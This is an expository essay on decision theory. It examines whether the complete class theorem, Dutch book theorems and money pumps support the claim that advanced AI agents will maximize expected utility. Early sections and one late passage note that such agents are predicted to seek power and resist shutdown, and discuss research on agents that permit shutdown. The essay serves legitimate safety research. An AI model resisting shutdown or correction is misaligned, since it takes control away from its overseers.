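# Do the complete class theorem and Dutch book theorems refute "There are no coherence theorems"?

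## What Thornley denied, and the dispute over the word "theorem"

In decision theory, a coherence theorem links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency in an agent's preferences or beliefs. Self-defeating behaviour includes accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, or paying to trade round in a circle. The most important kind of consistency here is expected utility maximization. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. An agent is representable as maximizing expected utility if some assignment of utilities fits its preferences, even if it never does this arithmetic.

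Writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied on coherence theorems since about 2007. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI safety. In it he denied that any theorem has the content those writers needed. Commenters objected that such theorems plainly exist, and pointed to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem (on decision rules that no other rule beats) and to the Dutch book theorems (on bets that guarantee a loss). The dispute that followed was partly about mathematics, but a surprisingly large part was about what can fairly be called a coherence theorem.

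### The argument and its first premise

Thornley's target is an argument with two premises, the coherence argument:

1. There are theorems which state that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

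A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who accept the conclusion usually then argue that such agents will look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley attacks only the first premise. He traces it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2007 that an agent can avoid "vulnerabilities" only if some utility function represents its preferences and the agent maximizes expected utility. The best-known statement of the premise is the essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who describes a large family of coherence theorems that all point to expected utility.

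One critic on LessWrong protested that hardly anyone Thornley cited believed anything so strong, since everybody knew that an extremely powerful AI could be irrational about a trifle that never comes up. Thornley, who posts there as EJT, answered that he was denying a much weaker claim, that for every agent not representable as maximizing expected utility, there is at least one possible situation in which it pursues a dominated strategy, whether or not that situation ever arises. The reply is good because the caveats his critics found in the literature mostly apply to the conclusion. For instance, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) cautions readers to infer only that advanced AI will face some pressure toward coherence, not that it must be coherent, but it states the first premise without qualification.

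### Completeness and preferential gaps

The result people most often have in mind is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other (that is, it likes the one at least as much as the other).
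- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a gamble on X or Z to a gamble on Y or Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other, so an agent whose preferences match a utility function can compare any two options. A single violation of Completeness therefore rules out the representation, even if the agent satisfies the other three axioms.

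The theorem derives a representation from axioms and does not concern dominated strategies. Someone who wants to support the first premise has to show separately that violating an axiom leaves the agent worse off. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem and the similar Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given. Cox's theorem, which also appears regularly on these lists, concerns only degrees of belief.

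Thornley argues that an agent can lack a strict preference between X and Y in two ways. An indifferent agent weakly prefers X to Y and also Y to X, while an agent with a preferential gap weakly prefers neither to the other, so its preferences are incomplete. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two, because an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference. This is Thornley's answer to the argument that completeness is trivial because an agent offered X or Y has to do something, so it prefers whichever it reliably takes and is presumably indifferent if it wavers.

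His example of indifference is a choice between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. The agent will prefer a pot if an eleventh bill is added to it, and will prefer the other pot if a bill is taken out. His example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, where the agent prefers neither. If the egg comes with an extra dollar, the agent may still have no preference between that offer and the album, although it would certainly rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone.

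No utility function can fit the second pattern. The agent has no strict preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg plus a dollar and the album, so all three must have equal utility. But the agent strictly prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg plus a dollar must have higher utility.

Several commenters doubted that a gap could show up in behaviour. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley described a case where it would, provided the observer already knows that the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. The agent picks A over B and then accepts a swap of A for B, so it seems to have no strict preference between them. The observer then offers it A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if this one declines, it has a gap.

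### What counts as a coherence theorem

Thornley uses "coherence theorem" in a strict sense, only for a theorem that states the first premise. Many of his critics used the term in a loose sense, for any theorem that connects avoiding some self-defeating behaviour with some consistency property, and in that sense his title was false.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the complaint by analogy with Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked ballots among three or more candidates can meet a short list of fairness conditions all at once. The theorem has assumptions, and some voting methods fall outside them. Someone could write a post titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems", define the term so that only a theorem about every voting system would qualify, and then accuse everyone who ever cited Arrow of an error. Habryka thought people who work on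 voting would be rightly annoyed.

Another commenter used Habryka's comparison against him, pointing out that Arrow's theorem does not cover approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If somebody argued from Arrow's theorem that all important elections were bound to be badly defective, it would be reasonable to ask whether the theorem's assumptions held. Habryka replied that he knew of such holes and had chosen the example because of them. He would have welcomed a post about the cases that coherence theorems miss, but he objected to the announcement that the theorems don't exist. This seems a fair criticism of Thornley's title. It counts less against the essay, since the coherence argument draws a conclusion about all sufficiently advanced agents, and the uncovered cases matter to such a conclusion.

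A different critic defended the loose sense with a formula of Yudkowsky's: if you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, then we can view you as having coherence property Y. Thornley invited people to fill in X and Y. If X is "pursuing dominated strategies" and Y is "representable as maximizing expected utility", no theorem fits. If Y is weaker, such as "free of circular preferences", a real theorem may fit, but then the coherence argument shows only that agents will have no circular preferences. On any reading, he argued, either the premise is false or it does not support the conclusion. The critic found this "totally fine", because a name for a rough category of theorems should not imply that somebody's argument is sound. That is true of names, but Thornley cared little about the name, and he told several people that they could use the term for whatever they liked as long as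 they gave up the premise.

### Shah's theorem

Thornley's most productive exchange was with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had published a well-known criticism of coherence arguments. Thornley had written that theorems need no substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments do. (A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had.) Shah thought this was confused, because theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", and X is an assumption. Thornley replied that X is an antecedent. "Suppose James is a bachelor; then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so whoever asserts it assumes nothing about James. This is logically correct, but to conclude that James is unmarried, one must still establish that he is a bachelor. Similarly, to apply a theorem about complete preferences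 to an AI, one must first establish that the AI's preferences are complete.

To show that a money-pump argument could be a theorem, Shah wrote one out. Take a finite set of possible worlds and a function A, where A(w₁, w₂) is the amount of money the agent would pay to move from world w₁ to world w₂. A negative amount means that the agent wants payment for the move. Suppose that nobody can pump money out of the agent, meaning that the payments never add up to more than zero over a sequence of moves that ends in the world where it started. Then for any three worlds, if A(w₁, w₂) > 0 and A(w₂, w₃) > 0, A(w₃, w₁) < 0.

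To prove this, suppose the first two payments are positive and the third is zero or more. Then the payments for going from w₁ to w₂ to w₃ and back to w₁ add up to more than zero, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can pump the agent.

For example, if the agent pays 1 dollar to go from w₁ to w₂, 1 dollar to go from w₂ to w₃, and nothing to return to w₁, it ends up where it started with 2 dollars less, and it will repeat the cycle. To avoid losing money, it would have to charge at least 2 dollars for the last step. The theorem claims only that the third payment is negative, so the supposition implies more than the theorem does.

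Shah was open about what the set-up takes for granted. The function depends on the two worlds and not on the date, so the agent's tastes never change. Someone has to be there to run the pump. And A returns a number for every pair of worlds, which Shah counted as an implicit assumption of Completeness. (Strictly, a table of prices leaves some room for gaps. An agent that demands five dollars to exchange the egg for the album, and five dollars to exchange them back, has a price for both moves and loses nothing on the round trip, yet an extra dollar on either side will not tempt it to trade.)

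Thornley accepted that this was a theorem but denied that it was a coherence theorem in the strict sense. He said it establishes acyclicity, meaning that the agent's strict preferences never run in a circle, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs the stronger condition of Transitivity for weak preference. He had found the same mistake in a paper by Omohundro, who ignores Completeness and so treats acyclicity as if it were Transitivity.

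Shah proved slightly more than Acyclicity. In the numerical case the last payment is zero, so the agent is indifferent between the first world and the third and has no strict cycle, but the pump still works. A commenter on LessWrong built a similar pump against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Thornley conceded the case but pointed out that it doesn't cover an agent that prefers A to B and B to C and has a preferential gap between A and C, which also violates Transitivity. Assuming Completeness would exclude this agent, but then the argument for Transitivity depends on Completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book, likewise assumes Completeness in his argument for Transitivity.

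### What Shah and Thornley settled

After a day of discussion, the two agreed on the mathematics. Thornley accepted Shah's description of a theorem in English, that if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, then it must be representable as maximizing expected utility. This is the complete class theorem, stated in enough detail for their discussion. Shah thought a money pump could justify Transitivity given Completeness, which would leave Completeness as the only extra condition, and Thornley went along with that as well. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he called the definition "pretty weird" and thought it a poor way to teach people.

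Shah and Thornley disagreed about whether anyone had made a mistake. Shah thought that an English summary of a theorem always loses something. Many assumptions are contained in the definitions, or in the form of a function like A, and a writer has to pick out the ones the audience might reject. He would have had more sympathy with advice to highlight Completeness when discussing these theorems, but he preferred to advise researchers to argue for, or openly assume, the claim that an AI will have goals at all. He also denied that the criticism was new, since he had argued years earlier that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. Thornley replied that putting mathematics into English is often hard but was not hard here. He said that writers who had the complete class theorem in mind needed only to add "if an agent has complete, transitive preferences", and that they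 would probably not have listed Cox and Savage beside it.

About a year later, Thornley sorted the replies into two kinds. Some people defined "coherence theorem" differently, and he didn't mind, because the first premise was still false. Others, such as Shah, thought the mistake was benign. Thornley disagreed because Completeness and Transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. He is right about this. Leaving out a condition is harmless when readers would grant it anyway, but here the condition is part of the conclusion. An agent must have complete preferences to be representable as maximizing expected utility, and an argument that assumes complete preferences can't also be the reason to expect them.

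But he went too far when he added that nobody had disputed his claim about the theorems in the meantime. Yudkowsky had disputed it under the original post, arguing that the complete class theorem, together with money pumps for Transitivity and Completeness, amounts to a counterexample.

In the same comment, Thornley cautioned that artificial agents might turn out to be representable as maximizing expected utility for reasons unrelated to coherence arguments, and that agents not representable in this way can still be dangerous. His purpose in making the correction was practical. He wrote elsewhere that researchers at MIRI had looked for a useful agent that would let people shut it down, and had failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, thinking that coherence arguments left them no choice.

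## What the complete class theorem and Dutch book theorems prove, and what they assume

Of the theorems on Thornley's list, the complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it concerns dominated strategies directly. The statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for choosing actions based on data. He proved that every rule that no other rule dominates is the best one under some prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world before any observation.

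### Wald's theorem

In the simplest version there are finitely many states, and the agent doesn't know which one is actual. It chooses a policy, which fixes an action for every observation it might make. Each policy has an expected utility in each state, so it can be represented as a list of numbers, one per state. (Statisticians usually list expected losses instead, which only changes the sign.) The agent may also randomize. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, the mixture's list is the average of their lists. One policy dominates another if its number is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one.

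Suppose the states are rain and no rain, and three policies have utilities (4,0), (0,4) and (1,1) in those states. Neither (4,0) nor (0,4) dominates (1,1), since each does worse in one state, but an even mix of them has expected utilities (2,2), which dominates (1,1). No prior makes (1,1) best either. If the probability of rain is p, the three policies have expected utilities 4p, 4(1 − p) and 1, and at least one of the first two is always 2 or more.

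If the third policy yields (3,3) instead, nothing dominates it. The two numbers in any mixture of (4,0) and (0,4) add up to 4, so no mixture reaches 3 in both states. The third policy has the highest expected utility for any prior that gives rain a probability p between 1/4 and 3/4, because 4p and 4(1 − p) are then both at most 3.

More generally, Wald's theorem shows that every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. The theorem requires randomized policies, because without them nothing would dominate (1,1), even though it isn't best for any prior. The complete class theorem gets its name from a slightly stronger result. Statisticians call a class of policies complete if every policy outside the class is dominated by some policy inside it. The policies that are best for some prior form a complete class, provided that the numbers have an upper limit and the set of available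 lists includes its upper edge.

In the proof, each list is a point, with one axis per state. Because the agent can randomize, the available points form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The points that beat an undominated policy in every state also form a convex set, and none of them is available, since an available one would dominate the policy. The two sets therefore don't overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface (a straight line in two dimensions) runs between them.

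The equation of this surface has one coefficient per state. If the agent weights each list's numbers by these coefficients and adds them up, no available policy has a higher total than the undominated one. None of the coefficients is negative, because the points that beat the policy extend without limit along every axis, and a negative coefficient would eventually put some of them on the wrong side of the surface. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the prior probabilities. For the policy worth (3,3), one suitable surface is the line on which the two numbers add up to 6. Its coefficients are equal, so it gives rain a probability of 1/2, and tilting it gives the other priors between 1/4 and 3/4.

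*There are no coherence theorems* states the result as an equivalence: a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. Textbooks prove the two directions separately, with different requirements on the prior. A policy that is best for a positive prior is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher expected utility. The prior has to be positive here, since someone certain of rain is indifferent between (4,0) and (4,3), even though (4,3) dominates (4,0). In the other direction, the hyperplane guarantees only that no coefficient is negative, so some may be zero.

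Thornley's wording is still correct if every available policy is a mixture of finitely many basic ones. The set of points then has flat faces and corners, so the surface can be tilted until all its coefficients are positive. The wording can be wrong if the set has a curved edge. Suppose the agent can have any two non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most 16. Nothing dominates (4,0), but it is best only for an agent certain of rain, since any probability of no rain makes some nearby point on the curve better. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* restores a version of the equivalence by allowing infinitely small probabilities. None of this affects the dispute over the coherence argument.

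### Where Completeness enters

The complete class theorem assumes completeness in its setup, which assigns each policy a single number in each state. Consider a policy that yields the Fabergé egg if it rains and the wedding album if it doesn't. If an agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, no pair of numbers can represent its preferences between them.

Yudkowsky pressed Thornley on why the theorem should not apply to such an agent, and Thornley answered in four steps. Without Completeness, the agent has no real-valued utility function, so no list of real numbers represents its policy. Without such lists, there is no equation for a hyperplane between the available policies and the ones that would dominate the agent's own, and without the hyperplane, there is no prior for which the policy maximizes expected utility.

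This is right about Wald's proof, and it shows that the theorem doesn't cover the agent. Showing that the agent can avoid dominated strategies needs a separate argument.

The theorem also assumes more than the complete and transitive preferences that Thornley mentions. The number for each state is already an average over the observations the agent might make there and over any coin it tosses. To count a toss between 4 and 0 as worth 2, the agent must already maximize expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities, so its preferences must satisfy Independence and Continuity. An agent averse to risk in utility itself could reasonably deny that (2,2) describes the even mix, and then (1,1) need not be dominated. Wald derived the prior but took the utilities for granted, and the English summary on which Thornley and Shah agreed omits that assumption.

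### Several utilities at once

Thornley stops a little too early at the second step, because a result that has no single number may still have several. Suppose the agent values money and sentiment and has no exchange rate between them. It strictly prefers one result to another only if the first is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Each policy then has two numbers per state, or four if there are two states. The same geometric argument applies, so any undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the four numbers, with no negative weights.

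In a sense, the agent maximizes expected utility when it makes a single choice, but the weights that fit the choice don't describe the preferences behind it. Suppose the egg is worth 5 in money and 1 in sentiment, the egg plus a dollar is worth 6 and 1, and the album is worth 1 and 5. If the agent picks the album over the egg plus a dollar, a weight of 1 on money and 2 on sentiment fits, giving the album 11 and the egg plus a dollar 8. If it picks the egg plus a dollar, a weight of 2 on money and 1 on sentiment fits, giving the egg plus a dollar 13 and the album 7. The agent's preferences allowed either choice, and no fixed weights describe them, because no single utility function fits an agent with a gap in its preferences.

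With more than one state, the weights may not correspond to a single prior and a single utility function. Suppose an agent can have 4 units of money or 5 of sentiment if it rains, and 5 of money or 4 of sentiment if it's dry. It plans to take the money if it rains and the sentiment if it's dry. No other plan yields as much money in the rain and as much sentiment in dry weather, so no plan dominates this one. But taking the money in the rain makes sense only if a unit of money is worth at least 1.25 units of sentiment to the agent, and taking the sentiment in dry weather makes sense only if it is worth at most 0.8. A weighted sum therefore fits the plan only if the relative weights of money and sentiment can change with the weather.

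Economists have a more faithful way to describe such preferences. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent that satisfies the other axioms but not Completeness still has a weaker kind of utility function. If the agent prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility, but X can also have the higher expected utility when the agent doesn't prefer it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that a set of utility functions captures the preferences exactly. The agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the agent has a gap between X and Y.

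A LessWrong commenter with much the same picture proposed a "coherence conjecture" that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would behave as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before a game and then followed that function throughout. Thornley liked the conjecture and said that it roughly matched a known theorem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did prove the part about preferences, but the die roll is a further claim about behaviour. The plan of taking money when it rains and sentiment when it is dry is a counterexample to that claim, since no single exchange rate would produce it.

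Another commenter suggested that a result of this sort would be a coherence theorem if "expected utility" were interpreted more broadly. It would be one in the loose sense, but it does not support the first premise of the coherence argument, which requires a single utility function.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. If its betting prices match its credences, the agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. The tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents,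 and the agent would owe a dollar on one of them, again losing 20 cents.

The Dutch book theorem covers every case of this kind. The probability axioms require that no price is negative, that a ticket on a logical truth costs the full dollar, and that, when two propositions can't both be true, a ticket on "one or the other" costs the sum of their separate prices. If an agent's prices violate these axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the theorem is of little use without its converse, because agents who obey the axioms might also be open to a sure loss.

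David Lewis found a version for updating. The rule called conditionalization is that, after learning E, the agent's credence in A should equal its earlier credence in A given E. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall, and of 0.8 that it will rain if the barometer falls, but plans to go only to 0.6 when it sees the fall. A bookmaker sells it three tickets at its own prices:

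- 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the barometer falls and it rains
- 40 cents for a ticket that pays 80 cents if the barometer doesn't fall
- 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls

The agent has spent 90 cents. If the barometer doesn't fall, it gets 80 cents back. If the barometer falls, it gets 20 cents, and the bookmaker buys back the ticket on rain at the agent's new price of 60 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents either way. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent which conditionalizes is safe from such strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, crediting Bas van Fraassen, that the bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent will deviate. The Dutch book argument therefore counts against planning to follow another rule, but not against every unplanned change of mind.

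Thornley's claim that Dutch book arguments place "no constraints whatsoever" on an agent's preferences is too strong. An agent that values a ticket at 60 cents prefers the ticket to 59 cents and prefers 61 cents to the ticket, so constraining its prices also constrains some of its preferences. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, said that credences that break the probability axioms violate the laws of preference between options. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the defect in the credences and the preferences together.

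Even so, Thornley is right about what matters for the coherence argument. The theorems constrain preferences between bets and sums of money, and an agent with coherent credences may still have a preferential gap between the egg and the album. The theorems also assume a good deal about preferences. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) breaks each such argument into three premises, only one of which is a theorem. Dutch book arguments also assume that a package of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. But someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets and sensibly refuse to take both.

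### Buying and selling prices

The usual set-up also assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it is equally willing to buy or sell. This is itself a completeness assumption. An agent might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on rain and sell one for no less than 60 cents. At 50 cents, it will neither buy nor sell, and the same is true at 51 cents. It has no preference between the ticket and 50 cents, and adding a cent doesn't create one, so it has a preferential gap.

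If the agent has the same prices for tickets on no rain, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from it. The agent might buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect a dollar, or sell both for $1.20 and pay out a dollar. No other combination works for the bookmaker either. If we assign rain a probability of 1/2, every bet the agent accepts has a positive expected gain, so any package of them does too, and a package with a positive expected gain can't lose in every state.

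Hájek credits C. A. B. Smith with showing in 1961 that an agent with separate buying and selling prices can avoid sure loss without obeying the probability axioms, though obeying them is still sufficient. In 1991, Peter Walley gave Dutch book arguments for weaker constraints on such pairs of prices. The classic theorem applies only to agents that already have a single price for each bet, so it can't be used to argue for Completeness, at least where bets are concerned.

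The agent in Hájek's extreme case never pays anything for a one-dollar ticket and never sells one for less than a dollar. This makes it immune to every Dutch book, but it also turns down almost every good bet. The agent with prices of 40 and 60 cents has a milder form of this problem. If somebody offers it both tickets at 45 cents each, its preferences allow it to refuse both and so forgo a sure gain of 10 cents. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments under *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent that passes up free money is dominated too.

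Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational agents have sharp credences. In his example, an agent knows that somebody will offer it two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Bet A is favourable if the probability of H is below 60 percent, and Bet B if it is above 40 percent. An agent whose credence in H spreads from 10 to 80 percent may therefore see each bet as optional and refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is dominated.

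Elga later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he conceded that it doesn't rule out one rule for spread-out credences, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. An agent that follows this rule and foresees its own choices will notice that if it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B and make a sure $5, and that if it refuses Bet A, it will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. So it accepts both. This shows that an agent can pass Elga's test without maximizing expected utility. However, an agent that follows the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. The rule also doesn't support incomplete preferences, because it gives every option a single number and so ranks any two of them. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele also argue that an agent with spread-out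 credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

An agent with real gaps needs a different remedy, and the obvious one is to plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga rejects this. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. She stands to win or lose the same amounts on Bet B whether or not she was offered Bet A earlier, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A but leave her free to refuse it if Bet A was never offered. But this is an argument about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced agents will do. An agent that carries out such plans never refuses both bets, even if rationality doesn't require it to carry them out.

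## Whether money pumps can force preferences to be complete

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to *There are no coherence theorems* with a comment in which he tried to construct such a theorem. The complete class theorem needs an agent with complete and transitive preferences, so he proposed a money pump for each condition. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, he will charge you a penny for each trade around the circle, leaving you with the good you started with and three pennies less. If you can't compare two goods, he will swap one for the other in whichever direction helps to complete such a circle, and he doesn't expect you to object, since you have no preference either way. He concluded that the two pumps and the complete class theorem together make a coherence theorem.

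Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent with circular preferences can escape the pump if it knows the whole series of offers in advance, because it can stop trading before it loses anything. His remedy is to ask for the payment first. The agent holds A and can pay a penny to end the trading at once. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. Its strict preferences determine each choice. At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second offer it would therefore take B, which it prefers to C. The first offer is then a choice between A less a penny and B. The agent prefers A less a penny, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer.

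The money pump against agents with gaps in their preferences can't rely on a strict preference at the crucial steps, and Thornley focused his reply on this. Yudkowsky asked him for a concrete example, saying that anyone could point to a rock and claim the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong example, since we can represent it as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His agent has gaps in its preferences but can otherwise be as powerful as you like. Yudkowsky still wanted to know what such an agent would do. This exchange includes the remark that passing up free money also counts as being dominated. Another commenter replied that you can be unable to compare an apple with a banana and still gladly give up the apple for a banana and $10,000. Commenters also asked how Thornley's agent was dominated,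 and got no direct answer.

### A pump that the agent can refuse

Yudkowsky reasonably asked for a concrete case, and the standard money pump for Completeness provides one. Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Let A be the Fabergé egg plus a dollar, A- the egg alone, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A- but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A, and someone offers to swap A for B. If the agent accepts, the same person offers to swap B for A-. The agent has no preference against either swap, and if it makes both, it ends up with the egg alone, though it could have kept the dollar too.

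In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a money pump that repeats. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for something slightly better, swaps that for A, and can then repeat the cycle. They mention that an agent might protect itself by making plans or by taking its past choices into account, but they leave the problem for another occasion.

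Chang's pump is non-forcing. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but require neither, so the agent can refuse one without acting against any preference. Gustafsson himself thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes. The agent might make the first swap and then keep the album. The would-be exploiter would then have only traded an album for an egg and a dollar.

This is the weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. An agent with a gap in its preferences has no reason to object to a swap between two options it can't rank, considered alone. But it does have a reason to object if that swap, combined with earlier ones, would leave it with something worse than it started with.

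### Thornley's policy

Thornley turned this into a general policy: the agent never chooses an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded the egg and the dollar for the album will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. An agent with the same preferences that got the album some other way may accept that trade. The policy therefore makes an observable difference to behavior, as Yudkowsky had asked.

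Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades are coming.
- It can reason by backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and allowing for them in its earlier ones.

He includes the second and third because an agent that loses money through ignorance or bad reasoning may have nothing wrong with its preferences.

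Suppose the agent passes up X and then faces a choice between Y and Z. It foresaw this choice and would have taken X if both Y and Z were worse, so at least one of them is not worse than X. Now suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore X to Z. Both options would then be worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

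The remark about free money shows a gap in the policy's wording. Suppose the agent has just the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it refuses the first swap, it forgoes a dollar. Thornley uses this case against AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's suggested rule of trading only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. But Thornley's own policy, read literally, also allows the refusal, since the agent hasn't yet turned down anything better than the egg.

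An agent that knows the trades in advance can solve this by planning. It picks an outcome to which it prefers nothing else within reach, and follows the route that leads there. If there are finitely many outcomes and no circles in its strict preferences, such an outcome always exists, and no choice along the route goes against a preference. (Sami Petersen later proved theorems about a rule of this kind.)

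The policy also runs into difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $10 for a gamble that pays $100 nine times out of ten and $1 otherwise, and it gets the $1. Someone then offers it $9 for the $1. The agent should obviously accept, but the policy forbids the trade because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. The policy also forbids keeping the $1, so the agent has no permitted option. When a commenter raised a case of this form, Thornley limited the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. With this limit, the agent can take the $9, and it ends up with less than it could have had because of bad luck.

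Taken literally, the amendment is too permissive, because any chance event releases the agent from the policy. Someone could toss an irrelevant coin after the agent has accepted the album and then offer it the egg alone. Under a better suggestion from the same thread, the agent first rules out whatever its preferences can rule out, then applies the original policy only to what remains. In the gambling case, its preferences rule out the $1 and leave the $9. In the egg and album case, its preferences rule out neither option, whether or not anyone tosses a coin, and the policy then rules out the egg.

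### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson uses Chang's pump as a step towards one that the agent can't rationally refuse. He needs Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. It follows that an agent holding the album isn't irrational if it swaps the album for the egg alone, since it has no preference between them and can no longer get the dollar. But making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational, since the second isn't.

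From this he derives a rule of precaution: if you can take A, and your only alternative is to go on to a choice between A- and B, you must take A. The rule supports a pump like the following one. The agent holds the egg and a dollar and will receive up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Pay 50 cents and keep the rest.
2. Pay the whole dollar and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg and the dollar for the album.
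4. Swap the egg and the dollar for the album with one photograph missing.

At the fourth offer the agent has no preference, so it might accept the damaged album. At the third offer, precaution therefore requires it to take the complete album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg alone and the album, and the agent might choose the egg. So at the first offer, precaution requires it to pay 50 cents, although it could have kept the whole dollar by refusing all four offers.

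A commenter under Thornley's post argued that the rule of precaution treats gaps as if they were indifference. If you are indifferent between an apple and a banana, a tiny risk that choosing the apple will get you a slightly worse banana is enough to break the tie. If you can't compare them, there is no tie to break, but the rule still requires you to take the banana, however small the risk.

Thornley's agent escapes for a different reason. It knows that once it has refused the complete album it will also refuse the damaged one, so it needs no precautions. Gustafsson would call this a violation of Decision-Tree Separability, and he argues in his book against agents that stick to plans in this way. If he is right, the agent is irrational. But the coherence argument needs the premise that an advanced AI's choices will not depend on options it can no longer reach. An agent that refuses the egg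 because it remembers the dollar makes that premise false, even if it is irrational. Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise, and he writes that his money-pump argument against circular preferences does not aim to show that avoiding them is useful.

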